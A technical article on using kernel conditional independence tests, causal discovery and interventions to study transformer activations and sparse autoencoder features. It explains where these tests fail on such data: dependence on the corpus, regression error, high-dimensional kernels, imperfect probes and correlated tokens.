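# Testing conditional independence and causal assumptions in neural network internal representations

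## Background: activations, conditional independence and causal graphs

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers, its activations. Anyone who can run the network's code can record its activations on thousands of inputs and treat the recordings as a data set. Researchers can then use three families of methods to test whether two activations are independent, whether one influences another, and whether an estimate of that influence is reliable. Kernel independence tests detect dependence of almost any shape, constraint-based causal discovery infers causal graphs from many independence tests, and instrumental variable methods can estimate causal effects despite hidden common causes. Researchers developed all three for studying systems like patients, economies and genes, where noise enters at every step and nobody knows all the causal connections.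 A language model, by contrast, is a deterministic program, and its developers know every connection in it.

### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes how the model computes these probabilities. The model looks up a vector for each input token in an embedding matrix, and each layer in turn updates these vectors. After the last layer, another matrix and a normalising function turn the vector at the last position into probabilities.

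Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

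where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors entering layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is $h_{\ell-1}$ plus the attention output. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it and none replaces it, so the stream at any layer equals the embedding plus the sum of all outputs so far. An attention head in layer 20 therefore receives the embedding plus 38 earlier outputs, two from each of 19 layers. Nearly everything upstream has a direct line to nearly everything downstream.

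An activation can be one neuron's output, the vector that an attention head produces, or the residual stream at one layer and position. Neurons are the obvious variables to test, but Barez and colleagues report that a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions in the same space. They treat superposition as a hypothesis, and there is some evidence that it is not the only cause.

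The usual tool for recovering such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train on a large collection of recorded activations. Its encoder maps an activation vector $h$ to a longer vector $z$, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Training minimises the average of

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The squared term penalises bad reconstructions, and the other term penalises large entries in $z$, which drives most of them to zero on any given input. Each entry of $z$ is an SAE feature with its own direction in activation space. Most features do not closely match any single neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared a random subset of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in all preceding layers, and for 82% of them the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

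SAE features have a weakness as statistical variables, though. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many different sparse decompositions can reach similar values of the training objective. Unlike a neuron's output, which is measured, an SAE feature is an estimate, so any errors in the SAE carry over to tests on that feature.

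### Where the randomness comes from

Independence is a property of random variables, but a trained network has almost nothing random in it. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, every operation in a language model's forward pass (one run from input to output) is deterministic, although some other operations on graphics processors give results that vary from run to run. Users of a hosted model still see variation, mainly because the server groups requests into batches whose size changes with load (Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison, 2025). A researcher can remove this variation by holding the conditions fixed. Chatbots also draw each new token at random from the output probabilities, but the chosen token then becomes part of the next input.

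The variation in a table of activations comes from the choice of inputs. If $X$ is a text drawn from a corpus, every activation is a fixed function of $X$, and the corpus determines the joint distribution of any two activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) leaves probability out of its causal theory of networks because the networks are deterministic. A statistical approach has to reintroduce probability by sampling texts from the corpus. It also has to avoid conditioning on too much, because every activation is constant given the complete text, and so is trivially independent of every other variable.

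### Conditional independence and the choice of corpus

Two variables $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$, written $A \perp B \mid C$, when

$$p(a,b \mid c) = p(a \mid c)\,p(b \mid c)$$

for every value $c$ that can occur. Someone who already knows $C$ learns nothing more about $B$ from seeing $A$.

Suppose a text drawn at random from a corpus is equally likely to be about sport ($C=1$) or cookery ($C=0$). Units $A$ and $B$ each fire with probability 0.9 on sport texts and 0.1 on cookery texts, independently of each other given the topic.

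| Texts | Both fire | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cookery | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Whole corpus | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Whole corpus, if A and B were independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Units $A$ and $B$ each fire on half the corpus. If they were independent, they would fire together on a quarter of it, but they do so on 41%. The probability that $A$ fires is therefore 0.82 when $B$ fires, compared with 0.5 overall. Among sport texts, however, $A$ fires with probability 0.9 whether or not $B$ fires.

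The network is deterministic, so the 0.9 comes from the corpus. A tenth of the sport texts lack whatever $A$ responds to (a player's name, say), a tenth lack whatever $B$ responds to (a score), and the two absences are independent. If the same tenth of the sport texts lacked both, each unit would still fire on 90% of sport texts, but they would fire together on 90% of them instead of the 81% that conditional independence implies, even with the same weights. The dependence across the whole corpus also varies with the mix of texts. If a share $q$ of the texts is about sport, the covariance of $A$ and $B$ in the original example is $0.64\,q(1-q)$, which is 0.16 for an even split, about 0.006 when 99% of the texts are about sport, and zero when all of them are.

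Similar problems arise in real models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer of the language model BERT. Among 164,246 sentences from Quora, the top ones seemed to be about the meanings of song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones had nothing to do with song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested a third interpretation. SAE features also depend on the corpus used to train the SAE. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a hypothetical SAE trained on texts in which profession and gender are correlated. An intervention on one of its features might then fail on texts in which they are not correlated.

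Ordinary sampling noise also affects results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated the search for circuits, the subsets of a model's components thought to carry out a task, on resamples of the same data. The circuits changed from one resample to the next, more so in larger models, and their average error in reproducing the whole model's behaviour was 0.440, higher than under the study's other resampling schemes. More data might reduce this variation, but it would not help with neuron 221, where the results are stable within each corpus but differ between corpora. For that problem, *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which an account of a real mechanism should also predict behaviour on inputs that preserve the mechanism and break the competing shortcuts.

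### Testing for it

Researchers have only a sample, not the true probabilities, so they use a hypothesis test to judge independence. The null hypothesis is $A \perp B \mid C$. The researcher computes a statistic from the sample and rejects the null if the statistic passes a threshold. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, and the level of the test, often 0.05, is the permitted rate of such errors. Power is the rate at which the test rejects a false null. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) state that a test has valid level at a given sample size only if its rejection rate stays within the permitted limit for every distribution that satisfies the null.

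When $C$ takes only two values, conditional independence is easy to test. As Shah and Peters note, one can test $A$ against $B$ separately for each value of $C$ and combine the results. For 1,000 texts from the example, a standard chi-squared test that ignores topic gives a statistic of about 410, against a threshold of 3.84. Within either topic, the statistic averages about 1 and exceeds the threshold about 5% of the time, as expected under independence.

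A test with low statistical power can miss a real dependence. Suppose each unit still fires on 90% of sport texts, but the two fire together on 81.5%, slightly more than the 81% that independence requires. The test detects this dependence roughly one time in four with 500 sport texts and about 95% of the time with 5,000. A researcher with 500 texts will usually find no significant dependence, but would be wrong to conclude that there is none. Constraint-based causal discovery is prone to this mistake because its algorithms treat each failure to reject independence as a finding of independence.

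Activations are usually continuous, so we can't simply test whether $A$ and $B$ are independent within each value of $C$. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* that a continuous $C$ takes each value only once in a sample, which leaves a single pair $(A,B)$ per value. Any test must therefore assume something about how smoothly the distribution of $A$ and $B$ changes with $C$. Unconditional independence is much easier to test, and many good tests exist, including those based on the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence.

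### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, attach an assignment to each node,

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the direct causes of $X_i$, also called its parents, and $U_i$ is a noise term from outside the model. All the randomness enters through the noise terms. Inside a network, only the input has one.

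Three small patterns determine how arrows relate to independence:

- In a chain, $A \to C \to B$, the ends are normally dependent, and become independent given $C$.
- In a fork, $A \leftarrow C \to B$, the same holds. The topic example is a fork.
- In a collider, $A \to C \leftarrow B$, it is the other way round. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair coins, and let $C$ fire if at least one of them does. Given that $C$ fired, $A$ has probability 2/3. Given also that $B$ did not fire, $A$ is certain.

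D-separation extends this to graphs of any size. A set of nodes $S$ blocks a path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle node is in $S$, or a collider that is not in $S$ and has no direct or indirect effects in $S$. If $S$ blocks every path between two nodes, it d-separates them.

Three assumptions link the graph to data. One is the causal Markov condition, under which each variable is independent, given its direct causes, of all variables it does not directly or indirectly affect. Equivalently, every d-separation in the graph is a conditional independence in the data. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that this condition follows if the graph has no cycles and the noise terms are independent of each other.

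Independent noise terms amount to causal sufficiency, the assumption that no unmeasured variable causes two or more of the measured ones. The assumption fails if the topic column is deleted from the example, because topic is then an unmeasured cause of both $A$ and $B$. They still have a correlation of 0.64, although neither causes the other. Any study that records only a few activations risks violating the assumption in the same way, because it leaves the text and most of the upstream computation unrecorded.

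Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition. It holds when the data contain no independences except those that the graph implies. It can fail when effects along different paths cancel. In an example adapted from Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, let $X_2 := 2X_1 + U_2$ and $X_3 := -6X_1 + 3X_2 + U_3$, with $X_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ independent. Substituting gives $X_3 = 3U_2 + U_3$, so $X_3$ is independent of $X_1$ even though $X_1$ affects it both directly and through $X_2$. A network can also violate faithfulness without such a cancellation, because its activations are exact functions of one another.

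Even if all three assumptions hold, independence tests rarely identify a single graph. The chain in either direction and the fork all imply only $A \perp B \mid C$, so no amount of topic data could distinguish them. Colliders imply a different independence pattern, which discovery algorithms use to orient arrows. In a network, the order of layers also helps, since an activation in layer 12 cannot cause one in layer 5 during the same forward pass.

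### Observing and intervening

To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, which cuts the arrows that lead into it. The notation $do(B=1)$ marks this off from merely seeing that $B=1$. In the topic example, seeing $B$ fire is evidence that the text is about sport, so the topic probabilities shift to 0.9 and 0.1:

$$p(A{=}1 \mid B{=}1) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

Forcing $B$ to fire tells us nothing about the text, so the topic probabilities stay where they were:

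$$p(A{=}1 \mid do(B{=}1)) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for a model that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, one can decode refusal from that layer. But this doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, because something earlier may cause both the activations and the refusal. Overwriting the activations and measuring the refusal rate tests directly whether the layer contributes to refusal, though only for the prompts and kind of edit used in the experiment. They also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported. They attributed this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

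Economists can rarely rerun an economy with one variable changed, but researchers can measure and manipulate a neural network's variables with perfect precision, as Geiger and colleagues stress. Observational methods are still useful for two reasons. Testing every pair of several thousand features by intervention would take millions of experiments. The variables of interest are also often concepts, and researchers can't manipulate a concept until they know which activations represent it.

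### Three graphs that are easy to confuse

A "causal graph of a language model" can mean three different things, and studies do not always make clear which one they are after.

The computation graph has the network's own components as nodes, and the architecture fixes its arrows, so we don't need statistics to discover it. Geiger and colleagues remark that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, but a human reader can't understand the model from millions of weights. A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph.

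The nodes of a concept graph are features or human-level concepts, such as a text's topic or sentiment, and the arrows represent influence between them inside the network. Researchers usually want this kind of graph, but it is the hardest to determine because they must choose the nodes before they can look for arrows, and a concept may be spread over many neurons that also carry other concepts. The corpus also limits the choice of nodes. Joshi and colleagues observe that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover them as separate variables.

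The nodes of a world graph are the things that the text describes. For example, rain causes wet streets, and people who write about one tend to mention the other. A network trained on their writing may encode some version of this relation, but Joshi and colleagues warn that a model's architecture and training can make the structure it learns differ from the one in the world.

Suppose one feature fires on mentions of rain and another fires on mentions of wet streets. Their activations will be dependent over a large corpus, and a causal discovery algorithm may well draw an arrow between them. But the dependence could exist only because writers mention both, even if neither feature affects the other inside the model. If one does affect the other, the influence need not run from rain to wet streets, as it does in the world. A model that generates text from left to right computes the activations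 at each position only from that position and earlier ones. In the sentence "The streets were wet because of the rain", any influence between the two mentions therefore has to run from the wet streets to the rain.

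## How kernel tests of conditional independence work and when they fail

A correlation coefficient measures only straight-line dependence. If $A$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and $B = A^2$, then $A$ determines $B$ exactly, yet their correlation is zero. Kernel tests can detect such dependence because they compare similarities between texts instead of the raw values. If pairs of texts with similar values of $A$ also tend to have similar values of $B$, then $A$ and $B$ are dependent.

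### HSIC step by step

A kernel is a function $k(a,a')$ that scores how similar two values are. For continuous variables the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(a,a') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-a'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. For binary variables an identity kernel is enough: it equals 1 if the two values match and 0 if they don't.

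Given $n$ texts, let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of similarities in $A$, and $L$ the corresponding matrix for $B$. Centring a matrix subtracts its row and column means and adds back the overall mean, so that every row and column sums to zero. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the centred matrices, the statistic is

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}.$$

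With the identity kernel and four texts on which $A$ is 1, 1, 0, 0, each entry of $\tilde K$ is ½ if the two texts have the same value of $A$ and −½ otherwise. If $B$ is also 1, 1, 0, 0, all sixteen products of corresponding centered kernel entries are ¼, so HSIC, their mean, is 0.25. If $B$ is 1, 0, 1, 0, eight products are ¼ and eight are −¼, so HSIC is zero.

A permutation test turns the statistic into a p-value. Shuffling the $B$ values among the texts destroys any link with $A$ but keeps each variable's own distribution unchanged. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original one, whose HSIC is at least as large as the observed value. In the four-text example, $B$ has six distinct arrangements and two of them reach 0.25, so the p-value is 1/3. Four texts are too few to reject independence even when $A$ and $B$ are identical.

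For binary variables with an identity kernel, HSIC in the whole population has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \sum_{a,b}\bigl(p(a,b)-p(a)\,p(b)\bigr)^2.$$

In the topic example, the joint probability differs from the product of the marginal probabilities by 0.16 in each of the four cells, so HSIC is $4 \times 0.16^2 = 0.1024$. With 1,000 texts, a shuffled sample has an HSIC of about 0.00025 on average and exceeds 0.00096 only 5% of the time, so the test easily rejects independence. The same formula gives $4/27 \approx 0.148$ for $A$ and $A^2$, whose correlation was zero.

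### From HSIC to KCI

To test independence given $C$, a researcher first has to remove whatever $C$ explains. The classical method is partial correlation: fit a linear regression of $A$ on $C$ and another of $B$ on $C$, then correlate the residuals. For jointly Gaussian variables, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. For other distributions, He and colleagues prove that $A \perp B \mid C$ if and only if

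$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[w(C)\,\bigl(f(A)-\mathbb{E}[f(A)\mid C]\bigr)\bigl(g(B)-\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid C]\bigr)\Bigr] = 0$$

for all functions $f$, $g$ and $w$ with finite variance. The functions $f$ and $g$ pick up nonlinear dependence. The weight $w$ is there because $A$ and $B$ might depend on each other positively at some values of $C$ and negatively at others, which would cancel on average.

The KCI test, which Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, introduced, checks a very large family of such functions at once. It relies on the fact that a kernel is an inner product, $k(a,a') = \phi(a)\cdot\phi(a')$, where $\phi(a)$ is a long and often infinite list of transformations of $a$. KCI regresses every transformation of $A$ on $C$ by kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear method with a penalty $\lambda$ on complicated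 functions. Nobody has to write the list out, because the similarities between residuals follow directly from the kernel matrices:

$$K_{A|C} = R\,\tilde K_A R, \qquad R = \lambda(\tilde K_C + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The same step for $B$ gives $K_{B|C}$. In the version that He and colleagues analyse, the statistic is then

$$\mathrm{KCI}_n = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k_C(c_i,c_j)\,[K_{A|C}]_{ij}\,[K_{B|C}]_{ij}.$$

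This is essentially HSIC applied to residuals, except for the factor $k_C$. That factor gives more weight to pairs of texts with similar values of $C$, so it serves the same purpose as $w$.

Shuffling no longer gives a valid p-value, because it would break the link between $B$ and $C$ as well as any link between $B$ and $A$. The test would then reject whenever $A$ and $B$ were related through $C$. Zhang et al. instead showed that, under conditional independence, $n$ times the statistic approaches a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables. The weights come from the data, and one can simulate the sum or approximate it with a gamma distribution. He et al. point out that the published argument works for the true conditional means, but it is unclear whether it works for estimated ones, and Zhang et al. agreed.

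Recent work mostly uses the wild bootstrap, which recomputes the statistic many times, each time multiplying the term for texts $i$ and $j$ by $s_i s_j$, where each $s$ is a random sign. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues prove in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) that this gives the right level in the large-sample limit, even when the regressions are estimated. But the theorem requires separate data for training the regressions, and even in the most favourable case it covers, the size of the training set must grow faster than the square of the size of the test set.

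Zhang and colleagues simulated their test with 200 or 400 samples and one to five conditioning variables. The false rejection rate stayed close to the nominal levels of 1% and 5%, but the test missed more real dependence as the number of conditioning variables grew. Later studies found that it performed worse than these simulations suggested.

### A simpler test and faster ones

Shah and Peters propose a test for single numbers $A$ and $B$ that needs no kernel at all. Fit any regression $\hat f$ of $A$ on $C$ and any regression $\hat g$ of $B$ on $C$, and multiply the two residuals for each text:

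$$R_i = \bigl(a_i-\hat f(c_i)\bigr)\bigl(b_i-\hat g(c_i)\bigr), \qquad T = \frac{\sqrt n\,\bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}.$$

This $T$ is the Generalised Covariance Measure (GCM). Under conditional independence its distribution approaches a standard normal, so a 5% test rejects when $|T|$ exceeds 1.96.

The main condition is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. Suppose there are 10,000 texts, the true residuals have variance 1, and both regressions have a mean squared error of 0.01. The regression errors can then shift $T$ by up to $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 = 1$, and a shift of 1 raises the false rejection rate from 5% to about 17%. If both mean squared errors are 0.05, the shift can reach 5, and a shift that large would make the test falsely reject almost every time.

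The GCM's simplicity reduces its power. It measures only the average covariance of the residuals, so it misses dependence whose covariance averages to zero over $C$ and nonlinear dependence between uncorrelated residuals.

Running HSIC on the residuals does not fix this, because Shah and Peters show that residuals can be dependent even when the variables are conditionally independent. Let $A = C N_1$ and $B = C N_2$, where $C$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Given $C$, $A$ and $B$ are independent and the best prediction of each is zero, so the residuals are $A$ and $B$ themselves. Both tend to be large when $C$ is far from zero, and their squares have a covariance of 2. HSIC detects this dependence, so the test wrongly rejects conditional independence. Two activations that are independent given the length of the text would cause the same error if their spread,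 but not their average, grew with that length.

KCI's other practical problem is that its running time and memory use grow at least with the square of the sample size. Strobl, Zhang and Visweswaran (2018), in *Approximate Kernel-Based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery*, replace the infinite list $\phi(a)$ with a few cosine waves, $\sqrt2\cos(w\cdot a + b)$, with $w$ and $b$ drawn at random. Products of these waves, averaged over many draws, reproduce the Gaussian kernel. Five waves each for $A$ and $B$ and 25 for $C$ were enough in their simulations. The test then needs only linear ridge regressions and a 5 × 5 table of covariances, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of samples. KCI ran out of memory at 5,000 samples on a laptop with 16 GB, while the two random versions, RCIT and RCoT, handled a million in a little over six seconds.

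The same study contradicts the favourable early results for KCI. With 1,000 samples and up to ten conditioning variables, KCI's p-values departed from the uniform distribution that a valid test produces under independence. Its power also seemed to rise as Strobl and colleagues added irrelevant conditioning variables, which can't happen in a well-calibrated test. The p-values from RCoT, which leaves $C$ out of the transformations of $A$, stayed closest to uniform. Leaving out $C$ means that RCoT cannot detect some forms of conditional dependence that cancel on average, although Strobl and colleagues think such cases are rare.

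### Why no test is valid for every distribution

These tests all rest on assumptions about how smoothly $A$ and $B$ vary with $C$, and Shah and Peters prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. At any sample size, if a test of $A \perp B \mid C$ has a false rejection rate of at most $\alpha$ for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds, then its power is also at most $\alpha$ against every continuous distribution in which conditional independence fails. A 5% test with that guarantee detects real dependence no more often than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time. The result still holds when the variables are restricted to a bounded range.

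The proof works by encoding $A$ in the later digits of $C$. Start from a distribution in which $A$ and $B$ are dependent given $C$. Suppose one text has $A = 0.37$, to two decimal places, and $C = 0.518264$, to six. Replace $C$ with $C' = 0.51826437$, and do the same for every text. $C'$ is almost identical to $C$, but its last two digits give the value of $A$. Once $C'$ is known, $B$ provides no further information about $A$, so $A$ and $B are conditionally independent given $C'$. (A little extra noise keeps the distribution continuous.) Placing the digits of $A$ far enough along makes the original and modified data sets so similar that the test rejects about as often on both. If the test rejects more than 5% of the time on the dependent data, it therefore also does so on the conditionally independent data, where rejection is an error.

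The theorem does not apply to unconditional tests like HSIC, because a permutation test controls false rejections for any distribution. It also does not apply to tests that condition on a variable with only a few values, such as the topic label. Strictly speaking, it does not apply to stored activations either, since a 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, but this helps little when $C$ is a vector that never repeats in the sample.

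A real network is unlikely to store one activation in the distant decimal places of another, but Shah and Peters also give a less contrived example, in which $A$ and $B$ both equal $e^{-C^2/2}\sin(\omega C)$ plus independent noise. The sine wave oscillates faster as $\omega$ grows, which makes it harder to learn. For each of three sample sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000), they found a frequency high enough to push the GCM's false rejection rate above 5%. Something similar could happen in a residual stream, where a concept may occupy a direction with very little variance. A regression that penalises complexity will tend to ignore that direction, so any influence the concept has on both $A$ and $B$ will stay in the regression's residuals.

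### Regression error in practice

He et al. ask why these tests fail so often on ordinary data, where nothing is deliberately hidden. They prove that if the true conditional means were known, a version of KCI would have valid level at every sample size and would detect any fixed dependence given enough data. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from estimating those means by regression.

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$, but the regressions are off by $\Delta_A(C)$ and $\Delta_B(C)$. The residuals then contain these errors, and both errors are functions of $C$, so the residuals are dependent. With linear kernels on $A$ and $B$, the expected value of the statistic is

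$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[k_C(C,C')\,\Delta_A(C)\Delta_A(C')\,\Delta_B(C)\Delta_B(C')\bigr]$$

instead of zero, where $C'$ is an independent copy of $C$. Errors usually vary smoothly, so two texts with similar $C$ have errors of the same sign, and the product is positive. The rejection threshold, meanwhile, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the errors add 0.001 to the statistic and the threshold is $5/n$, the bias is a fifth of the threshold at 1,000 texts and twice the threshold at 10,000. Adding test data without improving the regressions makes false rejection nearly certain.

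The choice of kernel on $C$ also matters. Earlier work mostly reused the kernel that best predicted $A$ or $B$, but He et al. built a case where that choice fails. $C$ is standard normal, and the noise in $A$ and $B$ has correlation $\sin(\beta C)$, which averages to zero, so the GCM can't detect this dependence at any sample size. For $\beta = 1$ and noise of variance 1, their formula gives an expected KCI statistic of 0.022 with a bandwidth of 0.1 on $C$, 0.101 with a bandwidth of 1, and 0.004 with a bandwidth of 10. The statistic is smaller at 0.1 because a narrow kernel compares too few texts, and at 10 because a wide kernel mixes regions where the correlations have opposite signs.

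One remedy is to choose the bandwidth that maximises estimated power on training data, which worked when the regressions were accurate. With 1,000 training points, false rejections stayed under control at every bandwidth. They rose sharply at some bandwidths when there were only 200 points, and the procedure tended to pick those bandwidths because regression error creates spurious dependence, which raises the estimated power.

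In a further simulation with a three-dimensional $C$, 200 training points and 200 test points, a nominal 5% test wrongly rejected conditional independence in 21% of runs when $A$ and $B$ depended on the same coordinate of $C$. The rate was 10% when they depended on different coordinates, because the errors of the two regressions then had less in common. The test missed real dependence in 0% of runs in the same-coordinate case and 8% in the different-coordinate case. With only 100 runs, the false rejection rates have standard errors of three or four percentage points, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

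The experiment closest to a study of activations used photographs of faces. It tested whether a full photograph helps to predict a person's age, given the same photograph with one region masked. Here $C$ was the masked photograph, and the regression was a neural network. With a network pretrained on a large image collection, the p-values stayed above 5%, which suggested that the masked regions were unimportant. He and colleagues then trained the same network from scratch. It predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region. The faces were the same in both cases, so the drop came from the weaker regression. A study that reported only the second set of p-values would have treated them as evidence about faces.

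Pogodin and colleagues offer three corrections, which they combine in a test called SplitKCI:

- They train two regressions of $A$ on $C$ using separate halves of the training data, and compare a residual from one with a residual from the other. In ordinary KCI, both residuals contain the errors of a single regression, so chance errors reinforce each other.
- They use additional $(B,C)$ pairs, where available, to improve the regression of $B$ on $C$.
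- They allow a simpler kernel in the regression of $A$ on $C$. The test can still detect any dependence in large samples as long as the regression of $B$ on $C$ is accurate.

In the simplest simulation, $C$ is a point on a circle, and $A$ and $B$ are noisy copies of it. With 100 test points and limited training data for $A$, KCI falsely rejected independence too often. SplitKCI's false rejection rate approached 5% fastest as the training data for $B$ grew. When the noise in $A$ was the square of the noise in $B$, the GCM almost never detected the dependence, while both kernel tests usually did. In the hardest design, with a 40-dimensional $C$ and 200 test points, the kernel tests did far better than the GCM, but none of them got the false rejection rate down to 5%. Language model representations typically have far more than 40 dimensions.

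Of these corrections, training the regressions on more data suits neural networks especially well, because a researcher with access to a model can record as many activations as compute allows, whereas a geneticist may have few extra samples. If $C$ is itself an activation, it makes sense to use most of the recordings to train the regressions and to keep the test set small. If $C$ is a human label, the number of labeled examples limits the training data.

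### Conditioning on an imperfect probe

Even a perfect regression can't correct for errors in measuring $C$. Suppose a researcher has no topic labels and uses a probe, a classifier trained to predict the topic from the model's activations. The probe is right on 90% of sport texts and 90% of cookery texts, and its mistakes are independent of $A$ and $B$ given the true topic.

Among the texts that the probe labels as sport, 90% are about sport and 10% are about cookery. Units $A$ and $B$ each fire on $0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 = 82\%$ of these texts, and both fire on $0.9\times0.81 + 0.1\times0.01 = 73\%$. If the units were independent given the label, both would fire on $0.82^2 = 67.24\%$, so their covariance is 0.0576. The covariance is the same among the texts labelled as cookery. Conditioning on the probe's label therefore removes about two thirds of the original covariance of 0.16.

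With 1,000 texts, the GCM statistic averages about 8.9, far above 1.96, and the researcher concludes that $A$ and $B$ are dependent given the topic. In fact they are independent given the topic and dependent only given the probe's label. A better probe postpones the problem without removing it:

| Probe accuracy | Remaining covariance | Texts at which the GCM rejects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
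| 90% | 0.0576 | about 100 |
| 95% | 0.0304 | about 250 |
| 99% | 0.0063 | about 2,600 |
| 99.9% | 0.0006 | about 166,000 |

The assumption about the probe's mistakes is also optimistic. If the probe's inputs include $A$ and $B$, its label is a collider, and conditioning on that label can create dependence between $A$ and $B$. Researchers can at least estimate the effect of the probe's errors beforehand by measuring its accuracy on labelled texts and repeating this calculation for their own sample size.

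### Activations as data

A kernel bandwidth that works in low dimensions can be far too small in high dimensions. Suppose $C$ is a residual-stream vector with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1. The squared distance between two texts averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of only 181. Zhang and colleagues used bandwidths between 0.3 and 0.8 for $A$ and $B$ after scaling each variable to unit variance. A bandwidth of 0.5 here would give a typical pair of texts a similarity of $e^{-16384}$, which a computer rounds to zero, so each text would be similar only to itself. In an HSIC test with such a kernel, every shuffle gives the same statistic and the p-value is always 1.

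A common rule sets the bandwidth to the median distance between samples. In this example, almost all similarities then lie between 0.59 and 0.62, and the informative differences are tiny. Real activations have correlated coordinates, so their distances vary more, but reducing the dimension first or using a regression suited to the data is still sensible.

The vector version of the GCM computes $T$ for every pair of coordinates and takes the largest absolute value. Its validity proof requires, among other things, that $(\log(d_A d_B n))^7$ be small relative to $n$, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the dimensions. For two 4,096-dimensional vectors and 10,000 texts, that quantity is about 7.7 billion. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the test may still work in this case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

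Another option is to avoid regressions that involve the long vector. In *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) predict a single number from a few measured variables, link each text to its nearest neighbours in a high-dimensional space, and check whether linked texts have similar residuals. Using this test, they found that the content of a chatbot's answer, represented by a text embedding, predicts its quality rating after adjustment for length and other recorded characteristics. The method could also test whether a hidden activation vector predicts some score, but it detects only differences in the average score and still needs meaningful distances between vectors.

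Heavy tails distort both kinds of test. If one of the 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1, it supplies about 71% of the average squared distance, so a Gaussian kernel mostly compares texts on that coordinate. Rescaling every coordinate fixes this. When a single text contributes nearly the whole sum of residual products in the GCM, $|T|$ is close to 1 regardless of the other texts, and the test can't reject conditional independence.

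SAE features are mostly zero, which breaks the median rule. If a feature fires on one text in a thousand, two random texts both have a value of zero 99.8% of the time. The median distance is then zero, and the formula for the Gaussian kernel divides by it. Rare firing also limits what any test can detect. Two independent features that each fire this rarely fire together on one text in a million. Even if two features never fire together, a researcher needs about three million texts to show at the 5% level that they do so less often than chance.

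All the tests described here assume independent samples, but tokens from one document share a subject, an author and a style. Suppose a study records 500 tokens from each of 100 documents, and 22% of the variance in each residual is common to all tokens of a document. The products $R_i$ within a document then have a correlation of about 0.05, even if $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$. The variance of their mean is $1 + 499 \times 0.05 \approx 26$ times what the formula for $T$ assumes. The 50,000 tokens carry about as much information as 1,900 independent ones, and a nominal 5% test wrongly rejects about 70% of the time. Taking one token per document avoids the problem but discards most of the data. For HSIC, a study can instead shuffle whole documents if they have the same length.

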